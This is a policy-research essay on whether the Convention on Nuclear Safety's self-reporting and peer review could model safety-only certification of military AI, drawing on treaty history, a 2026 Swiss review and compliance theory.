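# The Convention on Nuclear Safety as a Model for Safety-Only Certification of Military AI

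## Background: safety certification and the 1994 nuclear treaty

Military AI, meaning artificial intelligence that armed forces build or use, ranges from software that helps staff officers sort intelligence reports to weapons that can select and attack a target without further human command. Its failures can hurt people in other countries. A system that misreads a radar track could cause the downing of a foreign airliner or an exchange of fire that neither government wanted. Governments therefore have some interest in knowing how carefully their rivals build and test these systems. They have much less interest in letting foreign inspectors examine their own, because an inspector who learns enough to judge whether a targeting program is safe may also learn how to defeat it.

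Under one proposal, each state would certify in a written account that it adequately protects its military AI against accidents. Instead of sending inspectors, other states would read the account and ask questions about it. No state would have to give up a system or limit its use. The scheme relies on each state's own interest in preventing accidents at home or abroad.

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety is a rough precedent for safety-only certification. Under the treaty, states report to one another on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants and answer questions about their reports. It does not provide for international inspections or limit any state's nuclear capability. Its record is now long enough to examine, and anyone who wants to copy the arrangement for weapons software should know whether the reports were honest.

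### Two certificates for one weapon

Suppose a state operates an air-defence battery. Its software sorts radar tracks into missiles, military aircraft and airliners, and in one mode the battery can fire without waiting for an operator.

A safety certification of the battery is a formal statement that the state develops and uses it with adequate protection against accidents. The state would declare that engineers tested the software against civil air traffic, with poor radar returns and under jamming; that crews train on it and can stop it; and that a body outside the programme investigates failures and has the power to withdraw the battery from service. The evidence would be test reports, training records, an incident log and the law that gives the outside body its powers. A competent programme would have most of this anyway, and the state could describe much of it without revealing the range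 of the battery's sensors or weapons. It would need to be more guarded about some details, such as the conditions in which the software mistakes a missile for an airliner, because an attacker could exploit them.

In a restraint certification, the state would instead declare that it is not building or using a capability, or is keeping it under an agreed limit. For example, it might declare that none of its batteries has the automatic firing mode, or that no more than forty do. The evidence has to show that the mode is absent from every battery, or from all but the permitted number, including any batteries the state has not shown to anyone. Because the mode is software, the state could also remove it before a visit and reinstall it afterwards.

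Scholars of AI governance know that software is hard to verify because it changes quickly, its workings are hard to see, and the same program may serve civilian and military ends. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found verification to be a dominant theme in proposals for international agreements and institutions. Some scholars she covers are more hopeful. Mauricio Baker, for example, argued in 2023 that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware such as chips. That might work for a limit on training very large models, but counting chips would not show whether a particular weapons battery can fire by itself.

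A safety certificate therefore looks easier to support, and the motives behind it look better too. A state that neglects testing endangers its own crews and airliners, whereas a state that secretly keeps the automatic mode gains an advantage over a rival that gave it up. But the interest in avoiding accidents is mainly a reason to do the safety work, and not obviously a reason to tell a rival when that work has gone badly. Hatz also reports Jeffrey Ding's finding, from a study of American nuclear safety cooperation with Moscow and Beijing, that sharing safety information about the more complex technologies took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing something sensitive.

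### Safeguards and safety at the IAEA

Much of the writing on AI and nuclear governance takes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as its model. The IAEA, the United Nations system's nuclear body, was founded in 1957 and does two jobs that people easily confuse.

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses safeguards to verify that states do not divert nuclear material from civil use to weapons. States accept these safeguards by agreement, mostly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges them to. Inspectors visit the plants, check the state's records of where its material is, monitor instruments the agency has installed, and confirm fuel inventories.

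The agency publishes safety standards, but they are only recommendations outside its own operations and the projects it assists, and its expert teams generally visit a plant only when the state invites them. Monica Washington recounts in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, a 1997 law-review study, that the agency's 1960 rules allowed it to send safety inspectors in some circumstances. It never carried out an uninvited safety inspection, and in 1976 it rewrote the rules to refer to "safety missions" instead. States saw reactor safety as a domestic concern, unlike diversion, which they saw as a threat to international security. Agency officials feared that they would share the blame for an accident at a plant they had supervised. They also came to believe that a government's interest in safe operation was what the legal historian Paul Szasz, quoted by Washington,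 called "a sufficient surety", at least for the small reactors in the agency's own projects. Szasz published this in 1970, so the idea that a state's interest in avoiding accidents can replace inspection is more than twenty years older than the convention.

Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" tend to combine safety work with safeguards. According to Hatz, supporters cite promoting safe use, setting standards and conducting safeguards as functions of a single model; she does not mention the 1994 convention. Critics also treat the two together. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that IAEA-style verification would fail for AI because inspectors can find measurable traces of bomb materials, whereas AI is largely software. They may well be right about safeguards, but their argument does not apply to the agency's safety work, which never depended on finding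 traces. The agency's successes in detecting diversion are also not evidence that safety reports are reliable without inspections.

### From Chernobyl to the convention

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The first alarm abroad came from Sweden on the morning of 28 April, when monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear power station went off as workers were leaving after a walk across open ground. Staff found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings but evacuated everyone they could spare. Then a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast reported high readings, and Finland and Denmark confirmed high readings too (Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, *Chernobyl*, 1986).

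At 12.15 the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of very sensitive air-sampling stations to verify bans on nuclear tests. Its analysts examined the latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of radioactive isotopes showed that a reactor had failed, and wind data traced the air back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about one o'clock the analysts had a list of five possible sites in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening, as two Swedish surveyors recall in *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, a page by the Geological Survey of Sweden.

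Instruments that Sweden had built to check on other states' restraint exposed a safety failure, because a burning reactor releases material that anyone downwind can collect. The Soviet government had as strong an interest as any in avoiding such an accident, yet it admitted the accident only after its neighbours had measured the fallout. One emergency in one secretive state does not prove much about reporting in general, but it shows that a government can badly want to avoid accidents and still conceal one.

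States quickly addressed the most obvious gap by approving two conventions in September 1986, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. Fifty-one countries signed within hours, though Washington notes that a few years earlier states had been willing to accept only guidelines. Agreement on how to prevent accidents took longer. Western governments worried most about the older Soviet-designed reactors. Many of these lacked emergency cooling systems or a structure to contain a release, and they were often in countries without an effective regulator.

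In September 1991 thirteen European states proposed a draft resolution on nuclear safety at the IAEA. The agency's General Conference adopted the final text, IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Matters Relating to Nuclear Safety* (1991), on 20 September. It invited the Director General to outline a possible safety convention. It also reaffirmed that safety "should be enforced primarily at the national level", which settled much of the convention's approach to enforcement before it was drafted.

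Ninety experts from 45 countries held the first drafting meeting in May 1992. According to the IAEA's *The Preparation of a Nuclear Safety Convention* (1993), they agreed early that parties would report on what they had done and meet to review the reports, and by October they wanted a treaty "with an incentive character" that many states could join. The talks then stalled, mainly over whether to include radioactive waste and how to implement the treaty. Sweden gave way on waste, and its delegate told the General Conference in 1993, according to the IAEA record, that the country had accepted a treaty covering only civil power plants on the understanding that work on a waste convention would follow.

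The dispute over enforcement is more instructive for military AI. During the talks, the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, interviewed representatives of 24 states, 18 of which operated 87 percent of the world's civil nuclear power plants. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993) reports that 21 of the 24 opposed any international enforcement and preferred general principles to binding technical standards. They appealed to sovereignty and argued that negotiators would settle on standards lower than those the stricter countries already applied. Several added that the states with the worst reactors, which the treaty most needed to include, would refuse to sign a demanding one.

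The other three had no nuclear power plants but neighbored countries that did. They wanted binding standards and an international regulator, and two of them wanted mandatory inspections. Officials from two of the three rejected the argument about low standards. They said that Western plants already exceeded the proposed level and that the point was to bring the bad plants up to it. Some IAEA staff also had doubts. The deputy director of the agency's nuclear safety division told GAO that the convention would be technically flawed unless it dealt with the reactors people were worried about.

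States on both sides feared nuclear accidents, but they disagreed about whether an operator's fear of an accident would protect people across the border. With few exceptions, the states that would have to open their plants to inspection believed it would, and the neighbours that would only be exposed to the fallout doubted it.

The operators' position prevailed. Washington reports that the negotiators resolved the disagreement with the proposition that the "enlightened self-interest" of states would prove stronger than any outside control that international law could devise. The American government had taken a similar position throughout. When GAO urged it to reconsider its opposition to mandatory standards, the State Department disagreed and backed a convention based on principles. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), written to seek Senate approval of the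 treaty, presented the mild obligations as a way to bring countries in early and let them improve over time. After seven expert meetings, a diplomatic conference of more than 80 countries adopted the text on 17 June 1994. It entered into force on 24 October 1996.

The parties to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) call it "this incentive Convention" in the preamble, meaning that it relies on self-interest and mutual scrutiny rather than sanctions. It covers land-based civil nuclear power plants but not military facilities. The IAEA traces the treaty to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as well as to Chernobyl. Its *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) describes the peer review of national reports as the treaty's main innovation.

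The Convention's mild approach succeeded in attracting members. According to the *Summary Report* (2026) of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 97 states and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) had joined by April 2026, and 37 of these parties had nuclear power plants running, under construction or permanently shut down. The United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan all belong. Joining did not require these nuclear-armed states to give up any weapons or admit inspectors. Six signatories, including Israel, have never ratified the Convention.

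### Three ways for a report to fail

A safety report can mislead its readers through a false statement, an omission, or a mistake made in good faith. In the air-defence case, the state might write that it tested the software against civil traffic when it had not. It might describe its other tests accurately but leave out the one in which the software labelled an airliner as a missile. Or it might sincerely report that the tests showed the battery to be safe, when the engineers had never tried the conditions in which it fails.

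A government's interest in preventing accidents gives it a reason to find its own errors, though no guarantee that it will. That interest does little to prevent omissions, because a government can know about a defect, work hard to fix it and still not tell other countries. The convention also preserves states' right to withhold information on national security or commercial secrets. The negotiators plainly expected gaps, since an annex to the conference's final act gives the review meetings the task of identifying "problems, concerns, uncertainties, or omissions in national reports". GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1997) reports that American officials expected them too, predicting that national reports would vary in quality and detail, and that countries with many plants might describe their programmes in general terms instead of plant by plant. A foreign reader who has only the report has few means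 of catching an outright falsehood.

Has a shared interest in avoiding accidents kept the reports under the convention honest in all three respects? And what does the answer imply for states that would certify the safety of their military AI without accepting any limits on it?

The treaty text bears on the first question because it sets out what a state must disclose and what it may withhold. Theories of why states comply with agreements that nobody enforces are also relevant. The review meetings have produced a public record since 1999, but their debates are confidential, so the absence of exposed lies from that record is weak evidence of honesty. Japan's reports before the 2011 Fukushima accident provide a harder test because investigators later learned a great deal about what those reports had missed. Visits to plants by invited expert teams allow another comparison, between what a state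 writes and what outsiders see. For the second question, the closest nuclear evidence comes from military reactors and weapons plants, which the convention excludes. As with military AI, the state that wants to avoid an accident at these sites also has secrets to keep.

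## What the treaty requires and how reports are reviewed

Most of the duties in the Convention on Nuclear Safety concern what each state does at home. Article 5, in the text the IAEA published, requires each party to submit a report for other parties to review before every review meeting. The report must cover "the measures it has taken to implement each of the obligations", which means government actions such as passing laws, funding a regulator or ordering upgrades. A party can satisfy this wording without giving other states enough detail to judge how likely any one of its reactors is to fail.

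### Duties at home

Article 6 covers plants that existed when a state joined, including the old Soviet-designed reactors. The state must review their safety "as soon as possible" and urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements". If it cannot make a plant safe enough, it "should" carry out plans to shut it down as soon as practically possible. Shutdown is the most burdensome of these duties, and the change from "shall" to "should" makes it weaker than the others. In setting the date, the state may also consider its whole energy situation and the social, environmental and economic impact. A government that gets a third of its electricity from one old reactor could keep it running for years and defend the decision under this article. No foreign body can decide which improvements are practicable or when the plant must close.

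Article 8 requires each party to have a regulator with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Each party must also ensure "an effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy, since officials whose job is to get reactors built have a reason to overlook faults in them. The article does not define effective separation, so a party may describe a regulator inside the energy ministry as independent, and a foreign reader who has only an organisation chart will find that hard to dispute.

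Article 14 requires comprehensive safety assessments before construction, before commissioning and throughout a plant's life. The party must ensure that these are documented, updated to reflect operating experience and new safety information, and reviewed under the regulator's authority. It must also verify, by analysis, surveillance, testing and inspection, that each plant still matches its design and the national requirements. These assessments and checks remain national, but the article does more than any other to guard against mistakes made in good faith, because it obliges a state to keep looking for hazards it missed when it licensed the plant.

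Article 17 requires a state planning a new plant to consult nearby parties that the plant would be likely to affect. On request, the state must give them the information they need to make their own assessment of the effect on their territory. No other article entitles a state to data for its own safety analysis of another state's plant. Neighbours cannot veto the plant, and the duty to consult applies only to proposed plants. For existing plants, Article 16 entitles neighbours only to appropriate information for emergency planning.

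### What other states may see and ask

Article 20 requires the parties to meet to review the reports, and Article 21 limits the interval between meetings to three years. Each party must have "a reasonable opportunity" to discuss the others' reports and seek clarification of them. Article 27 largely determines how much clarification it gets, because it preserves every party's rights and duties under its own law to protect information. Its examples are national security information, commercial secrets, personal data and the physical protection of plants. Since the exemption depends on each state's own law, a legislature could widen it without consulting other countries.

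When a party shares protected information, the others may use it only for the purpose for which they received it. Their debates on the reports are also confidential. The IAEA defends this in its 2024 guide as a way to enable open and frank discussion. The argument has some force, because a regulator may admit a fault to foreign colleagues that it would not admit to a newspaper. But the same article allows a state to omit information from its report and prevents the public from learning whether the other parties noticed. An identical clause in a treaty on military AI would let a state lawfully omit the air-defence battery's failed airliner test if its secrecy law covered the result.

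Article 25 requires the parties to adopt by consensus and publish a document on the issues they discussed and the conclusions they reached. A party must therefore agree to the wording of any criticism of it in the document. If parties disagree about what the treaty means or how one of them applies it, Article 29 requires them to consult at one of their meetings, but provides no further step if that fails. The convention's 1997 sister treaty on spent fuel and radioactive waste also allows arbitration and other ordinary means of settling disputes if consultation fails.

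### What the treaty leaves out

The convention provides for inspection and penalties only within each country. Article 7 requires a national system for inspecting plants and enforcing licences, including the power to suspend or revoke them. Article 19 requires operators to report significant incidents promptly to their own regulator. The state must use existing channels to share "important experience" with foreign regulators, operators and international bodies, but the regulator need not pass each report on to other parties.

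Nothing comparable exists between states. No article allows an outside body to enter a plant or demand an operator's records, and nobody has the job of checking a national report against the plant it describes. The IAEA serves as secretariat. Under Article 28, it convenes and services the meetings and transmits information, and it takes on other tasks only if the parties ask by consensus.

The review meetings also do not formally find parties in breach of their safety duties, and failure to comply carries no penalties, as the nuclear lawyer Carlton Stoiber observed in 1999. The international lawyer Günther Handl quotes him in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 72* (2003). A majority of parties can call an extraordinary meeting under Article 23, so a single government cannot permanently prevent discussion of a subject. It can still block a conclusion, because substantive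 decisions need consensus.

A party may also build as many reactors as it likes, to any design that uses proven or tested technology and that its own regulator will license. The closest thing to a limit is the shutdown clause in Article 6, which concerns unsafe plants rather than the number or type of reactors.

### A Swiss report in the 2025–26 cycle

Switzerland published both its own report for the 2026 review meeting and the reviewers' conclusions, so outsiders can follow almost the whole review procedure in its case. This openness also makes Switzerland a favourable example, since a government with something to hide would be less likely to publish either document.

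The review follows the rules of procedure (INFCIRC/573), the guidelines on national reports (INFCIRC/572) and the guidelines on the review process (INFCIRC/571), all of which the parties adopt and amend by consensus. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023) describe an older version of the procedure. The current version dates from March 2025, and its Chinese text is the IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025).

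The cycle began on 5 September 2024, when an organisational meeting divided the parties into seven country groups. The organisers sort the parties by the size of their nuclear programmes and draw lots within each category, so no state can pick its reviewers and every group includes states with large programmes, small programmes and no reactors. If three of the seven parties with the most reactors land in the same group, the organisers draw again. Switzerland, with four operating reactors and one being decommissioned, went into Group 5 with China, the United States, South Africa, Mexico, Estonia, Qatar, Jordan, Niger, Syria, Madagascar, Sri Lanka, Portugal and Liberia. The group's officers, including the rapporteur who drafts its conclusions, had to come from countries outside it.

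On 1 September 2025, the day national reports were due, the Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate, or ENSI (2025), announced that it had submitted Switzerland's tenth. The report updated the account of Swiss compliance and took up issues from earlier meetings. The guidelines describe a national report as a self-assessment that should concentrate on unsolved problems and on what the state has done about old ones. They also encourage regulators to involve operators, who know their plants best but would also be hurt most by an unflattering account. In the American report, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, wrote a section on what the industry does for safety.

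Other parties then had until 15 December 2025 to post written questions on a restricted website. Switzerland received 101 and put 107 to others. France received more than 240, according to *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) by ASNR, its nuclear safety authority. These totals don't measure how searching the questions were, but some parties publish the questions. In *Answers to the Questions posted to Lithuania* (2026), the Lithuanian regulator, VATESI, was asked about the status of an agreement between the Baltic states on civil protection and whether Lithuania had begun to appoint the institutions that would organise evacuations. It replied that the three states had signed the agreement in June 2025 and that Poland had joined on 28 October, eight weeks after the national reports were due.

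A question like this can get a report updated and force its author to be precise where the first version was vague. It may even lead a regulator to discover that nobody has done the work. It is less effective against deliberate falsehood, because the same government writes both the report and the answer. A state that has invented a test result can also invent the details of the test, though it risks contradicting something it has published elsewhere.

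Switzerland answered all the questions it received by the deadline of 16 March 2026. It is uncertain how many of them came from its own group, Group 5. According to the summary report of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, eight of the other 13 members of the group sent no written questions to any party during the cycle, so only China, the United States, South Africa, Estonia and Portugal could have sent Switzerland any. Parties outside the group could also send questions, and those that did had the right to speak in the discussion.

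The country groups met in the first week of the review meeting, which ran from 13 to 24 April 2026. In each session, the state under review gives a presentation and responds to the written questions, and a discussion follows. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Switzerland* (2026) briefly summarizes the Swiss presentation. ENSI reported on its oversight of significant events since the last meeting, and the operator of the Leibstadt plant described inspection robots, indoor drones and the possibility of 3D-printing spare parts. The report includes a sentence on the robots' benefits but does not describe the significant events.

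After the discussion, the group agrees by consensus on the final text of this country review report, which the rapporteur has drafted beforehand from the national report, the questions and the members' comments. The group includes the state under review, so Switzerland had to accept the conclusions about itself. The reviewers sort their main findings into four categories, which the 2025 guidelines define as follows.

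| Category | Meaning | Switzerland, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | A difficult issue that may demand more than day-to-day work, or a weakness that the party needs to remedy | 1 |
| Suggestion | An area for improvement, in which the party needs to act to implement its obligations better | 0 |
| Good Practice | A new or revised practice, policy or programme that contributes significantly to safety; at least one party has proven it, few others have adopted it, and it would suit similar programmes | 0 |
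| Area of Good Performance | A practice, policy or programme that the party has carried out effectively and that deserves praise, even if other parties already do the same | 4 |

Only the definition of a Suggestion refers to the convention's obligations. A Challenge may reflect bad luck or a real failing, and the label does not show which the reviewers had in mind. This ambiguity probably makes Challenges easier to accept. The guidelines note that the state under review has often already identified the Challenge itself.

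At the previous meeting, in 2023, reviewers set Switzerland a Challenge over a shortage of qualified staff. The country had banned new nuclear plants, which made the field less attractive, while decommissioning work increased the demand for staff. Three years later, Switzerland reported that ENSI, its nuclear regulator, had added the equivalent of 20 full-time posts since 2022 and had begun to pair retiring specialists with their successors. A government assessment in 2021 had found staffing needs covered for the next five to ten years, and a later national study rated the risk of losing competence over that period as low. The study also recommended overarching national strategies for the longer term, which Switzerland told its reviewers the government did not have.

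Group 5 closed the old Challenge because it judged that government, regulator and industry had all taken concrete steps. It then set a new Challenge for Switzerland to establish an overarching national competence strategy. Switzerland had disclosed this gap itself and must now report on it at the next review. This is a modest success for the system, and it could help a regulator that wants its government to act. But both the evidence for closing the old Challenge and the idea for the new one came from Swiss sources, so the case offers no example of reviewers finding a fault that a state had left out.

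The Areas of Good Performance included the prompt dismantling of the Mühleberg plant and the continual updating of natural-hazard analyses. On other matters the group recorded facts without judging them. In 2018, the operator of the Gösgen plant submitted its latest periodic safety review, a full reassessment that Swiss law requires at least every ten years. ENSI published its verdict in December 2023. The country review report gives both dates but does not comment on the five years between them. There may be a good reason for the interval, and someone may have asked about it in the closed session.

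The group's final conclusions on compliance concerned only procedure. It concluded that Switzerland complied with Article 5 by submitting a report, with Article 24 by attending, and with Article 20 by giving a presentation and answering questions. It reached no such conclusion on Article 6, 8 or 14. Yet national authorities may present a good review as evidence of broader compliance. After the 2023 meeting, the Swiss regulator, ENSI, announced in *The CNS confirms* that Switzerland met the requirements of the convention, citing the reviewers' praise for its open and technically detailed reporting. ENSI was more careful in *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), where it reported a positive overall assessment with one key challenge.

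Switzerland will have to account for its competence strategy at the next review meeting, from 9 to 20 April 2029. Its report will be due in late August 2028 if the usual deadline of seven and a half months before the meeting applies. If Switzerland has no strategy by then, the most the reviewers can do is keep the Challenge open.

Switzerland chose to publish its country review report, whose pages are marked "Restricted". The secretariat publishes the national reports within 90 days of the meeting unless the party objects. For most other countries, the public record of the reviewers' findings is the summary report, which under the guidelines may not name any party except to list who submitted and presented a report. A government can therefore be publicly embarrassed for missing a deadline, but the summary report does not identify which country has a given safety weakness.

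A report adopted by consensus can be vague even about well-known facts. In April 2026 Russian forces were occupying Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blamed Russia by name and argued that the occupation prevented the Ukrainian authorities from exercising effective regulatory control. The summary report, which all the parties adopted, including Russia and Ukraine, says only that "one Contracting Party" could not fully meet its obligations because it had lost control of an installation through armed conflict. A footnote refers readers to the President's Report for the statements of parties that disagreed. ENSI described the negotiations over the text as long and hard-fought, and credited Swiss mediation with the result.

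The latest revision of the guidelines may soften the country reviews slightly further. Under the 2023 version, a country review report had to include points of agreement and disagreement and highlight "any areas of concern". Neither phrase appears in the IAEA's 2025 list of recommended contents, but the rapporteur must still present disagreements to the plenary, and the anonymous summary report should still list significant concerns. The new version also describes commenting on the draft reviews of other states as optional.

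### Soft duties and lenient reviewers

Lawyers have argued since the 1990s over whether such a treaty requires much of the states that join it. Menno Kamminga, writing shortly after its adoption, thought that it confirmed the "inward-looking, insular character" of nuclear safety law. The absence of any foreign judge is good evidence for his view. Katia Boustany in 1998 called the convention and its sister treaty on waste prime examples of the "art of legal 'evasion'". She thought governments had qualified their duties so heavily that one vague norm merely led to another, and the shutdown clause in Article 6 is good evidence of this.

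Handl, who reports both criticisms, thought they underrated the treaty. He argued that vague duties need not be a sign of bad faith, because states that cannot yet agree on details often begin with a loose framework and tighten it later. More importantly, the duties can be read alongside the international safety guidelines mentioned in the preamble, which "are updated from time to time" and can show states how to reach a high level of safety. These are chiefly the IAEA's standards, which most states already followed routinely. If reviewers keep asking a government why it departs from the standards, they may become binding in practice even though the convention does not make them legally binding. "Reasonably practicable" would then mean roughly what competent regulators elsewhere are doing.

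The Swiss case gives this some support. Swiss law requires safety measures to reflect the state of the art, the authorities use the IAEA standards to define it, and each new ENSI guideline incorporates the relevant international requirements. The reviewers noted this with approval. The convention's contribution is less clear, because a country with an established regulator and close ties to its European neighbours might well have adopted the standards anyway. Stronger support for the argument would require an example of a state that would have ignored the standards but changed course under questioning. Handl, writing after only two review meetings, had no such example.

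Handl was much less confident about the reviewers, because governments that judge one another know that their own turn will come. He quoted the Austrian lawyer Winfried Lang, who observed that real condemnations remain rare under peer review. Handl expected leniency to be a greater danger in nuclear matters than under other treaties, because states are sensitive about the security side of their nuclear programmes and may avoid asking others questions they do not want to be asked themselves. He thought the mixed country groups and the changes in their membership were sensible precautions against reviewers becoming too friendly, and the lottery has since strengthened these precautions. The parties have also responded to his complaint about restricted access. A delegation that sent no written questions may now at least observe any group's session, although non-governmental organisations are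 still excluded.

Other weaknesses that Handl identified remain. The review relies on each party's self-assessment, which under the guidelines he examined could take whatever form, length and structure the party believed necessary. That makes reports hard to compare. Stoiber had proposed a small set of common indicators, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, which would reveal a deteriorating record even if the prose did not. The country review report for Switzerland contains no such figures. Secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting an account that the reviewers have accepted, and the consensus rule lets any party block what it will not accept. Handl concluded that the process remained "hostage to individual Contracting Parties' goodwill, co-operation, and consent".

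Montjoie asked in 2015 whether the lack of compliance procedures is a real defect. It may matter less than it seems for the honesty of the reports. A committee with the power to declare a state in breach of Article 14 would still have to rely on the state's own report and answers, as Group 5 did, unless it could also send someone to the plant. It could act on a failing that a government admitted, but it would be no better able than Group 5 to detect one that a government concealed, and the prospect of a formal verdict would give every government a new reason to conceal failings. The lack of independent information is the more serious gap. A committee would be more useful against states that openly neglect their duties, because the facts would not be in dispute.

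Both sides argued largely from the treaty's wording and the design of its procedures. These show what a government may withhold, but not whether it used the exemptions to hide a dangerous plant or disclosed everything to the other parties anyway. Loose wording does not prove evasion, although Boustany's phrase implies that it does. Parties also fail to meet clear obligations. Thirteen submitted no report for the 2026 meeting, even though the duty to submit one under Article 5 is about as clear as any in the convention.

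## Why a state might report its own faults, in theory

The thirteen governments that sent no report in 2026 may have had something to hide, or nobody free to write one. Scholars of international law and politics have debated since the early 1990s which explanation usually applies when a state fails to meet a treaty obligation. The debate also covers the parties that did report, because we can learn little from their compliance if reporting was easy.

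### Incapacity or evasion

In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments seldom break treaties by deliberate choice. They conceded that nobody can prove this or the opposite view, that states keep their word only when it suits them. But they thought a tendency to comply was the more useful assumption for anyone trying to improve compliance, and gave three reasons to expect it. States negotiate treaties to fit their interests. Officials have no time to reweigh the pros and cons of every duty, so they mostly follow the rule. Officials who helped write a rule would also be embarrassed to break it.

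When states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes usually blamed vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was signed, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries, few of which could collect the figures without technical help. Their remedy for this kind of failure is discussion and assistance, an approach critics call the managerial school.

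Chayes and Chayes found that reporting records under treaties were generally disappointing. Other parties tend to excuse a missing report as a technical lapse, because reporting is rarely central to the bargain. The Montreal Protocol could not work without reported figures, so its members worked hard to get them, with some success. Reporting is nearly the whole bargain under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, so by the same reasoning its parties should be pressing hard for reports from the thirteen parties with missing reports.

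Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply and seldom punish one another, but objected to the conclusion that punishment is unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by three quarters. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She does not consider that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier pieces.

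States also choose which commitments to make, so Downs and colleagues asked about a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would otherwise have done. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each would gain most if the other cut its tariffs alone. The threat of a two-round breakdown is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of a permanent breakdown cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Deeper agreements need heavier punishments, and states that are unwilling to punish will settle for shallow agreements.

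Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reported a test of this idea on 50 environmental treaties that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or offered only non-binding arbitration, while ten named a specific sanction or procedure. He and his colleagues scored each treaty for the strength of its enforcement and for its depth, measured by how much states had changed their behaviour since signing it. The two scores had a high correlation, 0.74, but Downs admitted that his measure of depth was crude. It would also count a demanding treaty that everyone ignored as shallow, so the result may show that enforced treaties achieve more rather than that states add enforcement when they ask more of each other.

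Both schools also drew on military treaties. Downs and colleagues note that under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers were close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Vague treaty wording cannot explain a false tonnage. According to a historian they cite, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. These were failures of restraint certification, and the motive was to have bigger and therefore better ships.

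Chayes and Chayes describe a case from the 1980s that is closer to safety certification. The Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaching its treaty with Moscow on such defences. It set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each test against internal rules, and the unit applied them conscientiously. But the rules were classified, and they often depended on design features, such as limited power, that outsiders might not be able to observe. No Soviet lawyer had seen the rules, and Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. Similarly, a rival may have no reason to believe a military certificate, even if it is honest.

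### Whether weak treaties grow strong

A defender of the convention can concede that it required little in 1994 and argue that weak treaties become stricter over time. The ozone agreements are the favourite example. The first, in 1985, committed states to little more than cooperation on research and policy. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, states agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by then. C2ES's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, a paper on climate negotiations, likewise starts from the observation that international regimes often evolve gradually. Downs and colleagues were less impressed by the ozone case, citing two economists who concluded that the Montreal Protocol codified cuts that polluters were already prepared to make.

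In 2000 Downs, Danish and Barsoom tested more directly what they called the Transformational model, which recommends that a treaty include as many states as possible, demand little of them, play down enforcement and take decisions by near unanimity. The Convention on Nuclear Safety broadly fits this description. The three found that treaties built on these principles had shown "on average less co-operative evolution" than other treaties, as Handl quotes them in the Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin. Downs had already presented data from 21 environmental agreements that cast doubt on the growth in cooperation the model predicts. He also gave examples in which changes in relative prices appeared to have increased cooperation more than discussion among the members had.

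An average over environmental treaties cannot show how a nuclear one will develop. States may also prefer the mild design for subjects on which they agree least, in which case the subject, rather than the design, would explain the slow growth. Even so, the result counts against accepting a weak treaty on military AI now in the expectation of a strong one later.

If the managerial school is right, most gaps in the convention's reports come from understaffed regulators and unclear guidelines, and they should shrink as reviewers ask questions and offer help. If the enforcement school is right, states will perform the easy duties almost perfectly, fill their reports with what they already publish at home, and become much less candid when candour would harm their interests. A dull report with no known falsehood in it is consistent with both theories. The theories are easier to tell apart when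 a government knew about a serious fault, had the staff to describe it, and would have been harmed by disclosing it.

### When reporting a fault pays

Suppose a state's engineers have found a fault, and the government has made whatever repairs it can manage alone. If the government considers only its own costs and benefits, and expects nobody else to discover the fault, it will report it when

p × d × L > c + s

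Here p is the chance that the fault will still cause an accident, L is the loss the government would suffer from that accident, and d is the share of the risk that advice from other states would remove. Their product is the expected loss that reporting would avoid. The losses from reporting are c, which covers embarrassment and any regulatory action that follows, and s, the harm to security from telling rivals. Since embarrassment has no market price, c includes the amount the government would pay to avoid it.

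The table applies this to a reactor with an emergency cooling valve that sometimes sticks, and to an air-defence battery whose software sometimes labels an airliner as a missile when its radar is jammed. The numbers are illustrative, and the amounts are in millions of dollars.

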